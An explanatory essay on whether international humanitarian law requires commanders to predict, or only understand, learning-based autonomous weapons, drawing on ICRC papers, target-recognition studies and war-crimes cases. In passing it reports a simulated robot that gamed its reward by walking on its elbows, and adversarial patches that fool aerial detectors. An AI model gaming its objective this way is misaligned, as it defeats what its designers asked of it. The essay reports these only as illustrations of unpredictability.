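# Must a commander be able to predict an autonomous weapon, or only understand it well enough?

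## What is the disagreement about?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades. Newer ones increasingly run on software that developers train on data instead of writing rule by rule.

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, requires the commander to judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make that judgement without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit. If the software learned its behaviour from data, the weapon may also do something nobody expected. Lawyers and governments disagree about how much the commander must know beforehand. Some say the commander must be able to predict what the weapon will do. Others think a sound understanding of the weapon is enough, provided it gives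 good grounds for confidence that the weapon will act lawfully and that the commander can step in when needed.

States have argued over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts adopted a definition and a set of elements for a possible instrument. In November the states agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment to rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

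### How an autonomous weapon comes to strike

The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many scholars use nearly the same definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. It is very broad and does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it because a soldier buries the mine and whoever steps on it later sets it off. Lundgren and Wood also count anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions, and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. A missile that a human has aimed at one chosen tank does not qualify, however well it steers itself. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in 2025, excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target.

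After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, sound or radio waves. A fuse or a computer compares the readings with a target profile, which is a pattern of readings such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon attacks.

An artillery officer chooses the coordinates and the moment to fire, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target description, an area and a time to switch the weapon on. The weapon then strikes when its sensors detect something that matches the description. According to the ICRC, users therefore do not choose, and likely will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect. This is true even when the weapon works perfectly, because it results from the design.

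In the UN transcript of the 4 September session, the Group's chair recorded that the Geneva definition of 2026 still covers a weapon that works from a class of targets and itself determines which objects in that class to attack. The chair contrasted this with a case in which the attackers themselves have identified a particular formation.

### An example: hunting radars

Suppose a commander believes that the enemy has mobile air-defence radars somewhere in a 10-by-10-kilometre square of countryside. The radar crews move often and transmit only occasionally, so nobody can supply coordinates. The commander sends in loitering munitions, which are small uncrewed aircraft that carry warheads, circle until they find a target and then dive into it. Their target profile describes air-defence radars, and they may search for two hours.

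The commander knows what kind of object the munitions will look for, and the 100 square kilometres and two hours within which they will strike, but not which radar they will hit, exactly when or where, or who will be standing beside it.

This is one of the easier cases for an autonomous attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists military radars among objects that are military by nature, and contrasts them with a civilian bus that carried troops temporarily and then returned to carrying passengers. An air-defence radar will still be a lawful kind of target two hours later, while the bus may no longer be one. According to the ICRC's position paper, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. If the two standards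 lead to different answers even for radars in open country, the answers will differ far more for people in a city.

### What the commander has to judge

Three principles of IHL govern the decision to launch. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. In the example, the munitions must hit air-defence radars and not, say, the weather radar at a small airfield.

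Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying a radar in an empty field raises no proportionality problem, but destroying it after its crew has parked it beside a school may well be unlawful, even though the weapon's sensor readings could be identical in both places.

The law on precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

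"Commander" here means the person who plans, decides on or orders the attack and who must judge whether it is lawful. Several people often share this role. In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) use the term "user" for a person or group, including the operators who carry out an attack. In the radar example, one officer might draw the square, another approve the mission and a third watch the screen. The munition itself never counts as a commander. The ICRC insists that the decision to launch is always a human one, and that the legal assessment has to come before activation because the weapon then acts without human intervention.

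As Bruun and colleagues observe, IHL has no express rule on how predictable or reliable a weapon must be. This leaves room for two standards.

### Written rules and learned ones

An engineer can program a radar-hunting weapon to follow explicit rules, such as attacking if a signal lies in a certain frequency band, repeats at a certain interval and comes from the ground. Anyone with the specification can work out how the weapon will respond to a given signal, even if the rules are crude or mistaken.

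A learning system instead gets its behaviour from labelled examples. Developers collect many recorded signals or images and label each one as an air-defence radar or as something else. A training procedure then gradually adjusts the numerical settings inside the software until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the settings. One can feed the system a signal and see what it answers, but predicting how it will treat a signal unlike any in the training data is much harder because of how such systems generalise.

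If training stops before use, the munition has the same settings in use as it had when it was tested. If it keeps learning after activation, data from the battlefield changes those settings during use, and the weapon increasingly differs from the version that was tested.

Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, illustrates the difference by comparing a howitzer with weapons that learn in the field. A soldier who has learned to operate one M777 howitzer can operate any other. With a weapon that learns, the soldier would need to know both how the model works and what that particular weapon has learned in earlier fighting. Scherer imagines one that served in the Caucasus, where snipers often used houses with certain features. Sent later to Sana'a, it fires on a house with similar features and kills ten civilians. The officers had all used the same model before without incident.

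Many specialists doubt that a weapon can lawfully keep learning after activation. The ICRC considers that such learning may make a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and Lundgren and Wood write that systems able to rewrite their programs in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required for lawful fielding. But a few of the legal experts whom Bruun and colleagues brought together in Stockholm in 2022 thought self-learning could make a weapon more reliable, as long as testers had examined that capability before deployment. The harder argument is about systems whose training has ended, which testers can examine in a fixed form but nobody can fully explain.

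### The two standards

Under the prediction standard, a commander can lawfully use an autonomous weapon only if they can foresee what it will do or what effects it will have. In the ICRC's demanding version, commanders must assess the lawfulness of "all possible strikes" when they activate the weapon, across the whole area and period of operation, and must allow for every relevant change of circumstances they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC adds that this is feasible only if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small. In the radar hunt, the commander would have to consider every kind of object in the square that could set off a munition, and shrink the square or shorten the two hours if there are too many to assess.

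On the understanding standard, lawful use requires enough knowledge of the system to be confident, on good grounds, of lawful conduct and to intervene when needed. Some states and experts speak of a user who is "reasonably certain" of the effects, or who has "sufficient assurance". The experts in Stockholm, Bruun and colleagues report, listed what such a user should know at a minimum:

- the categories of persons or objects that the weapon could attack in its area and period of operation
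- what influences whether and when it attacks
- which features of the environment could affect how it functions
- how and when the user can interact with it
- what bears on the lawfulness of the attack
- the risks of error, malfunction and misidentification

Several of them thought it neither legally nor practically feasible to also demand deep technical knowledge of the programming. The agreed Geneva elements use related language. The chair presented them in September 2026 and described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

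The two camps agree on some points. States seem to agree that IHL does not require absolute certainty about the weapon, its surroundings or its effects. The ICRC wants commanders to understand their weapons as well as predict them, and it would ban systems whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The camps disagree about what to do when some uncertainty remains. If the commander cannot say what the munitions might do in part of the square, the prediction standard requires tighter limits or no launch. The understanding standard can permit the launch if the grounds for confidence are good and someone can still call the munitions off.

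### What "predict" can mean

Part of the quarrel comes from the word itself, which people use for at least three different things.

Predicting a weapon can mean foreseeing each action, for example that this munition will dive on that radar beside the bridge at 14:20. A commander can't predict any autonomous weapon this precisely, or even a landmine. A law that required it would ban all autonomous weapons, including the ship defences that navies have relied on for years. Still, the Stockholm experts disagreed over whether the user must foresee only what the weapon will attack, or also when and where. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States accepts uncertainty about time and place as long as the weapon keeps to its target profile and to an area fixed in advance.

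Prediction can also mean foreseeing the range of possible effects. The commander cannot say which radar the munitions will hit, but can say that they will hit only radars of certain types, inside the square, within two hours, with a blast of known size. The ICRC's "all possible strikes" is a requirement of this kind. A commander can meet much of it without examining the software, since fuel, warhead size and a fixed boundary limit the damage whatever the target-recognition program does. But those limits cannot keep a munition from diving on the weather radar if it stands inside the square.

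Predicting a weapon can also mean knowing how often it makes errors, which is closer to what engineers call reliability. Suppose tests show that one attack in fifty hits something other than an air-defence radar. If the commander sends twenty munitions, each attacks once and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. The figure is useful for comparing weapons and for deciding whether to launch, but the commander cannot tell from it whether the wrong object will be a burnt-out truck or an occupied building. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because all twenty munitions run the same software and may make the same mistake about the same object.

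There is also disagreement about whether error rates can count as prediction. The ICRC, writing about complex swarms, finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects from probability distributions alone. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, is more open to treating the question as one of degree. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), he suggests that states may need to set thresholds of trustworthiness that depend on what a system is for and how bad its failures would be.

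Prediction in any of these senses also depends on what the user knows about the location, as well as on the software. Bruun and colleagues distinguish a system's ability to perform as it did in testing from the user's ability to foresee its effects in a particular place. The munitions might behave exactly as they did on the range and still surprise a commander who did not know about the airfield.

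### Predicting without understanding, and the reverse

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, distinguishes two demands on a military system. Predictability means that the system does what people expect, and understandability means that people can understand why it does what it does. A weapon can meet either demand without the other.

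The radar-hunting software might pick out the right object in thousands of trials without anyone being able to explain how. Its record would support a prediction that it will do so again. Boothby asks whether such a record is enough. The software may be reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous one. For instance, if every radar in the trials was mounted on a truck, the software may have learned to find trucks. The prediction would then hold on the test range but fail on a road with civilian trucks, and the commander could not have known this from the test scores.

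Officers routinely trust subordinates whose exact actions they cannot predict. A commander who sends an experienced sergeant to clear a village cannot say which door the sergeant will open first or when the sergeant will hold fire, but knows the sergeant's training, orders and habits well enough to trust the sergeant to act lawfully. *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper on how soldiers and robots work together, applies this idea to machines. A commander can develop "functional confidence" in a system, enough to delegate to it within defined bounds, even though the machine never understands the mission as a person would.

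The comparison with the sergeant may hold only partly. Commanders understand sergeants partly because both are human, and they can ask a sergeant what went wrong and correct the problem. Boothby points out that it may be impossible to find out why an AI process failed, either in good time or at all. Confidence in a machine has to rest instead on what the testers tried, how closely the trials resembled the place of use, and what limits the commander has put on the mission.

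## Why can a learning system not be fully predicted?

An autonomous weapon's unpredictability comes partly from its trained network and partly from where it searches, what the enemy does, and how many weapons are in the air at once. Separating these causes is useful because a commander can do a lot about some of them and almost nothing about others.

### Reliability and two kinds of predictability

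The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which drew on a meeting with robotics experts, distinguishes reliability from predictability, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Reliability is how often a system fails. Predictability is knowledge of how the system will function in given circumstances, including the effects. The ICRC uses predictability in a narrow sense, to mean knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, and in a broad sense, to mean knowing what will happen when someone switches the system on in a particular place.

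An anti-personnel mine can be highly reliable, because it detonates every time something heavy enough presses on it. It can also be highly predictable in the narrow sense, because people know that weight sets it off. The ICRC still considers such mines highly unpredictable in the broad sense, along with munitions that seek out radars, because the user does not know who or what will set them off. Conversely, a machine can have a well-understood process and foreseeable effects but still break down often.

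According to the ICRC, every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in the broad sense, and machine learning can make it unpredictable in the narrow sense too. Predictability in the narrow sense is close to what Holland Michel calls understandability, so some of the knowledge the ICRC asks for as prediction is what the other camp would call understanding.

### A fixed program in a changing place

Even if a radar-hunting munition runs entirely on written rules, nobody can predict every signal that will reach its sensor. Over two hours and 100 square kilometres, vehicles drive in and out, crews switch transmitters on and off, hillsides reflect signals and civilians walk past. The outcome depends on all of this as well as on the program.

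Many air-defence systems, as the ICRC describes them, fire if an incoming object's speed and path fall within set ranges. A commander can be certain how such a weapon will respond to a given object, but not what will fly past. The weapon becomes less predictable when designers combine several sensors or write more complicated rules, even without machine learning. Predictability also falls when they give the machine a goal and leave the method to the software. For example, an engineer who specifies a vehicle's destination but not its route cannot say where it will be at a given minute.

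### Inputs unlike the training data

Many rules can fit the same training examples. If each type of vehicle in the examples always stood on its own kind of grass, a rule that responds to the vehicle's shape and a rule that responds to the grass would score equally well, and training can produce either. The two rules give different answers only when the vehicles appear on different ground.

Learning can produce odd results. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot whose developers rewarded it for walking with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It learned to flip over and walk on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground.

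Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for shortcuts of this sort in target recognition with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes pictures of the ground from radio echoes. A modern network correctly identified 99.1% of the vehicles in a public collection of pictures of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and left only a thin frame of ground around the edge. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

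That result shows that the background could reveal the answer, but not that a network given the whole picture relied on it. Shaya's second experiment, which used 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck, is better evidence for that. The network trained on pictures from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then had to recognise vehicles in a factory area, a town and a wood. It was right 96.8% of the time on fresh pictures from the training scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in the new scenes. A second network, given only the vehicles with the surroundings blanked out, was right 30.8% of the time in the new scenes, so the surroundings had been misleading the first one. But the second network was still wrong more than two times in three, so the background can explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

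Shaya also varied the angle at which the radar pointed down at the vehicles, while keeping the amount of training data constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45 degrees.

A network can also fail in ways its user is unlikely to notice. Shaya gave the network pictures of 30 vehicle types from two angles, and of ten other types from only one. With the widest gap between the angles, the network recognised those ten types only 9% of the time from the angle it had not seen them from. It did better, at 22.4%, when it had seen no vehicles from that angle. Apparently it had learned that any picture from the second angle must show one of the 30 familiar types, and it gave 89.5% of the pictures a name from that group. It still recognised the familiar types fairly well, so a user watching it work would have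 had little reason to suspect a problem. The network had to pick one of 40 names. Designers can add an "unknown" option, but a weapon whose software always picks the nearest match has the same weakness.

In Shaya's tests, the score under familiar conditions did not indicate the score under other conditions. That finding carries over to weapons in service, but the percentages do not. Most of them come from one network design, and confusing two kinds of van is less serious than mistaking a van for a missile launcher.

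Some designs lose less accuracy than others in a new place, but it is hard to tell beforehand which ones. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 programs that find landmines lying on the surface. All were trained on pictures from Italy, then tested on more Italian pictures and on pictures from the United States, where the ground, the camera angle and the look of the mines were different. Every program did worse on the American pictures. On a common 100-point measure of how well a program finds and labels objects, the five versions of one popular design fell from an average of 87.5 to 42.9. A different design fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. It scored highest on the American pictures but not on the Italian ones, so anyone choosing by the Italian scores would have passed it over. These programs are meant for mine clearance, but a buyer of weapons would face the same choice.

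Weather is an equally poor guide for an officer, because conditions that barely affect one system can seriously impair another. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a program trained on clear daytime road scenes lost about 24% of its score in rain and in snow and about 54% at night, but fog barely affected it. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone-detection software on matched pairs of artificial scenes, with and without bad weather. The share of drones the software missed rose by 15.8 percentage points in snow and by 12.7 in fog, which was among the worst conditions.

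The drone detector missed more drones, but its proportion of false alarms hardly changed. In a weapon, that would be fairly benign, since a munition that finds no target in the fog does not attack. Shaya's network gave vehicles the wrong names, which is much more dangerous if one of those names triggers a strike. A commander who is told only that "accuracy drops in bad conditions" does not know which kind of failure to expect.

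### An enemy who chooses the inputs

Unlike weather or terrain, an enemy looks for a network's weak points and will keep creating whatever conditions cause it to make errors. Those conditions may therefore be common in battle even if they were rare in a trial.

Camouflage is the oldest method. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured its effect at the Dutch research organisation TNO in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Then they tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. Most of these photographs were close-ups in which a person could plainly see the vehicle. The types were hard to tell apart because the camouflage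 covered the details that distinguish them.

As a remedy, the researchers used an image-editing program to paint artificial camouflage onto some of the training photographs. The score rose to 69.9, which recovered a little under half of the loss. The gain was largest for branches. The edited pictures did not help with multi-spectral covers until the researchers tuned the editing program on 14 examples based on real covers. So developers can prepare a network for a trick that they know about and can depict accurately, but they are less able to prepare it for one that the enemy has not yet used.

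Decoys make something worthless look like a target. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes how Russia sends unarmed foam and wooden drones along with its armed ones. Each carries a lens that reflects radar so strongly that the drone resembles an armed Shahed. According to media reports that Maurin cites, such decoys have made up half of some attacks on Ukraine. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reported in November that China is supplying Russia with growing numbers of inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones. Because the enemy decides where to put a decoy, it also decides where a munition fooled by the decoy will strike, which could endanger civilians if the decoy is not in an empty field.

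It is still uncertain how well decoys fool automatic recognition, as opposed to people. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and founded a company that makes decoys, has a commercial reason to think they work, but calls their effect on automated classifiers a proposal, not an observed result. Maurin suggests that a new imitation may succeed at first, then fail once developers have trained the software on confirmed examples. Experts made a similar point about the Russian vehicles with bold stripes that Chapple described in *Zebra Trucks* in June 2026. They said the stripes might hide a truck from a drone for a while, but any vivid pattern would soon stop working.

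An attacker trying to fool a detector can't fully predict the result either. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patterns that a computer had designed to make cars harder for a detector to notice from the air. The arrangement that worked best in simulation did not work best outdoors. Their experiment also gave the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, which an enemy army would seldom have. This is only partly reassuring for the commander, because a weapon's performance on a given day depends on the enemy's latest deception and the developers' latest update, and the commander may know little about either.

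### Many units at once

In a swarm, each munition responds partly to what the others do. If 20 munitions share their findings, and each can be searching, diving or out of contact, there are 3²⁰ possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion, not counting the positions of the munitions or the objects on the ground. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of these combinations.

The interactions between the munitions matter more than their number. If the 20 munitions worked separately, a tester could learn a good deal about all of them by studying one. Once they exchange reports, one munition's mistake can affect the others. If one labels a truck as a radar, its neighbours may use the report as evidence, and several may attack a vehicle that most of them would not have attacked on their own. Or, if each munition leaves alone any object that another has claimed, a false claim can draw the search away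 from a real radar. The group may do something that no rule describes even when every munition follows its rules correctly. The ICRC calls this "emergent" behaviour and considers the unpredictability of swarms a particularly serious concern.

### Learning after activation

When a system keeps learning in use, its response to a given input also depends on everything it has encountered since activation. To predict what it will do in its second hour, a commander would have to predict both what it will encounter in that hour and what it will have learned in the first.

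A weapon that keeps learning in use may learn the wrong lessons, because nobody on the battlefield labels the data. If the software treats its own past strikes as correct examples, one early mistake can make the next more likely. An enemy can also feed it misleading data. The ICRC gives the example of a chatbot that kept learning from its conversations and was soon producing extremist statements. The ICRC also notes that developers of most civilian products finish the training before release, because combining learning and use leads to more errors.

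Stopping the training has a drawback, though, because the war keeps changing. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that the longer a conflict lasts, the less the original training data may resemble it. If an army changes its uniforms, for example, software that learned to recognise the old ones gets worse even though its settings are the same. Developers can retrain the system between missions, but the commander then receives a weapon that differs from the last one.

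### Why opacity makes failures harder to foresee

If engineers could read a network's rule as they read a written program, they might see that it depended on the grass and warn the commander not to use it elsewhere. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two obstacles to understanding such a system. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it in theory but lack the skill or the time. A large network has too many connections for anyone to check, and if developers retrain it every few weeks, they may replace it before a review is finished. A system is opaque in principle if no human could understand it at all, for instance because its internal parts don't correspond to anything people can identify. Wood and Rebera think that practically all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque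 in both ways.

Researchers can now work out what some parts of a network respond to, but they can't fully explain how a large one reaches its answers. Wood and Rebera make the stronger claim that not even developers have a reliable method for seeing how such a system gets from an input to an output.

In practice, a commander can guard only against errors that someone has thought of. Wood and Rebera imagine security services whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A staff member looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The same error in an autonomous weapon leads straight to an attack. The user could have prevented the attack by restricting where or when the weapon operates, but only if they knew what triggers the error.

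A test score may not show whether a system has learned a sound rule or a bad one. Shaya compared the network from the first experiment, which was initially trained on ordinary photographs, with one initially trained on about 180,000 radar images. Both identified 99.1% of the military vehicles correctly. When the vehicles were blanked out, the network initially trained on radar images scored 79.2% and the other 73.3%. The ordinary scores did not show that the specialised network, which one might have expected to be the safer choice, was better at exploiting the ground around the vehicles.

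Shaya found this out without looking inside either network, so opacity does not make every failure unforeseeable. But researchers had suspected a problem with the backgrounds in that collection for more than 20 years, and Shaya knew what to blank out. No comparable test exists for a shortcut that nobody has suspected. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, has described the failures of autonomous systems as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". That is a fair description of individual failures but too pessimistic about kinds of failure, since developers already know to look for trouble with backgrounds, viewing angles, darkness and camouflage.

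### What limits on area, time and targets can do

Tighter limits on area and time help most with the unpredictability that comes from varied surroundings. A square with two-kilometre sides has one twenty-fifth the area of one with ten-kilometre sides, so a commander may be able to have someone inspect all of it before launch. A bus is less likely to arrive during a 15-minute mission than during a two-hour one. The ICRC observes that some environments are also simpler than others. An aircraft's autopilot is much easier to make predictable than a self-driving car because there are fewer things in the sky than on a street.

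A system also learns less after activation if its mission is short. Developers can remove this source of unpredictability altogether by ending training before use. Making a swarm more predictable depends on limiting the number of munitions and how much they communicate. Confining a swarm of 20 munitions to a smaller area could even make them interact more.

The chance that a weapon meets unfamiliar inputs depends more on where it is used than on how large the area is. Shaya's network would have done well across a wide expanse of sandstone but badly in a single factory yard. A commander who knows what the training data contained can choose ground that resembles it and avoid angles of approach that it lacks. Shaya proposes something similar for people who interpret radar images. They always know the viewing angle, so they can pass an image to a human analyst whenever the nearest reference image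 was taken from too different an angle. Restricting the target types helps less than it might seem to, because software ordered to attack only air-defence radars can still mistake something else for one.

These limits are least effective against deception. A short mission gives the enemy less time to observe the weapon and respond, but the enemy may have placed inflatable decoy launchers in the area before it begins. A narrow target profile can even help an enemy who discovers it, because the enemy then knows what to imitate.

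Limits on area, time or targets can make the network's opacity matter less, for instance when a smaller square leaves out the airfield and its weather radar, but they do not make the network itself less opaque.

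## How much foresight does the law of war already demand?

Even with limits on its mission, an autonomous weapon remains somewhat unpredictable. Whether that makes an attack unlawful depends on rules that states wrote decades before weapons contained learning systems. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never became a party, but the Protocol's main rules on attacks also bind states as customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as obligatory. None of these rules uses the word "predict," but they do require attackers to foresee certain things, which differ from rule to rule.

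### Directing an attack at something

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.

To comply, an attacker has to know roughly where the force will go and how far its effects will spread. Bruun and colleagues quote a commentator who gives the example of a blindly fired artillery shell. The gunner may understand the gun perfectly and still break the rule, because they have no idea what the shell will hit. An officer who sent radar-hunting munitions over a town without finding out what else there could match their target profile may break the rule for much the same reason.

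Lawyers disagree about how specific a "specific military objective" has to be. According to Bruun and colleagues, the phrase has traditionally meant one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. On that reading, the commander in the radar hunt has no specific objective at launch. Some of the legal experts who met in Stockholm thought the phrase could also cover a class of objects, such as tanks of a certain type. Others objected that Article 51(5)(a) forbids attackers from treating separate targets as one. But that provision applies to bombardment of a city, a village or a similar concentration of civilians, so the objection is strong if the munitions are sent over a town but weaker if they are sent over empty countryside.

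### Weighing harm that has not happened yet

The proportionality rule, in Article 51(5)(b), compares the civilian harm that "may be expected" with the concrete and direct military advantage "anticipated". Both phrases refer to what the attacker can foresee. Whether an attack is lawful under this rule therefore depends on what the attacker should have expected, even if the actual harm was far worse or nobody was hurt.

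The commander has to look further ahead for harm than for benefits. The ICRC reads "concrete and direct" as excluding speculative advantages. It counts indirect harm to civilians if it is reasonably foreseeable, no matter how much later or how far away it occurs. If a strike on a power line would shut down a hospital a week later, the commander must take that into account.

The article gives no guidance on small chances of great harm. Suppose a commander thinks a munition has a 2% chance of hitting a bus instead of a radar and killing all 50 civilians aboard, an average of one death per launch. The commander might weigh that one death against the radar, ignore the bus as too unlikely, or ask whether the radar is worth 50 lives. The wording fits each approach to some degree. The choice matters more for a weapon that an army uses often. Each commander could truthfully say that hitting a bus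 was unlikely, but an army that launches a thousand such munitions should expect about twenty of these strikes.

### Finding out, and calling off the attack

Under Article 57, foresight is partly a duty to gather information. Attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify a target, so they can't excuse themselves by not knowing something they could have found out. Later treaties on mines and incendiary weapons define feasible precautions as those practicable in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An officer with a day to plan and a reconnaissance drone therefore has to learn more about the ten-kilometre square than one whose unit is under fire.

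The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is influential but not binding. Bruun and colleagues report that it requires commanders to seek more information if they have even slight doubt about a target. It also calls for greater caution when the attacker has no direct view of the target, for instance because of distance or darkness. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has no such view, because there is not yet a particular target to see.

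Article 57 also obliges attackers to call off an attack once it "becomes apparent" that going ahead would be unlawful. The drafters evidently expected some sound decisions to turn out wrong, since a law that demanded perfect foresight would have little use for such a duty. But the duty presupposes that someone can notice the problem. Some states infer that a human must stay involved while an autonomous weapon operates, while others, including Germany, have argued that this is not always necessary. The duty has practical limits in any case. A gunner cannot recall a shell in flight, but that does not make artillery unlawful.

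### Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature

Customary law also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The test is whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances, and lawyers usually apply it before an army adopts the weapon. The 1987 commentary gives bacteriological weapons and the poisoning of drinking water as examples, but adds that indiscriminate attacks usually result from how attackers use a weapon rather than from the weapon itself. There is disagreement about whether the ban alone makes any weapon illegal, or whether a more specific rule against that weapon is also needed.

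The experts in Stockholm agreed about weapons that are "predictably unpredictable", such as one that attacks everything that moves. Beyond such extreme cases, several of them thought that the main constraint is the rule against indiscriminate use. For example, the radar-image software that Shaya tested recognised vehicles well on sandstone and bare soil but badly in a wood. A weapon with that software would not be indiscriminate by nature if armies normally used it in deserts, but a commander who sent it into a wood might still carry out an indiscriminate attack.

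### The reasonable commander

Courts have had to decide whose foresight counts, and at what point in time. The best-known answer comes from the *Hostages* trial, which an American military tribunal held at Nuremberg. One defendant, General Lothar Rendulic, faced a charge over his conduct in late 1944, when his army was retreating from Finland through the Norwegian province of Finnmark. He expected Soviet troops to pursue it, so he had the inhabitants removed and ordered the destruction of houses and anything else that could help the pursuers, but the pursuit never came.

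In 1948 the judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary. They still acquitted Rendulic on this charge, because the situation as it appeared to him could have led him honestly to conclude that it was necessary. They convicted him on other charges. Lawyers now use "the Rendulic rule" as shorthand for judging commanders by what they knew, or could have known, when they decided.

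The case was about destroying property during a retreat, and the judges stressed honest judgement, which a careless commander can still exercise. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, applied a stricter test in 2003 in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, its judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

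That case included the shelling of a football tournament in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. The crowd of about 200 included off-duty soldiers and many children. The judges reasoned that if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers, the harm to civilians would clearly have been excessive. Firing into the neighbourhood without checking what was there would also have been unlawful, so knowing less would not have improved the gunners' legal position.

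Under this test, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon is judged by what a competent commander would have expected from the available information, such as test reports, warnings from the developer, and maps of the area, rather than by whether they foresaw the particular strike. It is less clear how much a commander may take on trust, since few officers could evaluate a test report on a neural network, and neither case involved a weapon whose behaviour its users could not explain. The legal test is also hard to apply if nobody has tested the weapon in conditions like those of the attack. A reasonable person would not know what to expect either, and the legal test does not directly settle whether that person would have launched.

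### Rockets that miss by a kilometre

Two other ICTY cases concerned inaccurate weapons. On 2 and 3 May 1995, Serb forces in Croatia fired Orkan rockets at the capital, Zagreb, killing seven people and injuring 214. In *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007), the ICTY convicted Martić, the president of the self-declared Republic of Serbian Krajina, who had ordered the attacks.

The Orkan is an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres, and the launchers stood between 47 and 51 kilometres from Zagreb. At maximum range a rocket can miss by about 1,000 metres in any direction. A witness calculated that rockets fired from 49 kilometres scatter over an ellipse of 972 by 1,032 metres. Each rocket released 288 bomblets over about two hectares. Each bomblet contained 420 pellets that could kill at ten metres, so a single rocket spread roughly 121,000 pellets.

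Martić's lawyers pointed out that there were military targets in Zagreb. A Serb army report listed the Ministry of Defence, the Presidential Palace and the airport as targets for the first day. The rockets hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park. The judges considered the presence of military targets irrelevant, because at that range the Orkan was "incapable of hitting specific targets". They inferred from the nature of the weapon and Martić's knowledge of its effects that he had deliberately attacked civilians. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber upheld these convictions in 2008.

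Anyone who knew the weapon could have predicted that its rockets would scatter across a populated area much larger than any of the targets. That was enough to convict, even though nobody could have predicted where a given rocket would land.

The judges based their finding that the Orkan was "an indiscriminate weapon" on the firing range "in this specific instance" and on the density of the city. They also noted that armies mainly use the rocket against soldiers and armoured vehicles. The judgment is therefore better authority on how attackers may use an inaccurate weapon than on whether they may own one.

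### The 200-metre margin

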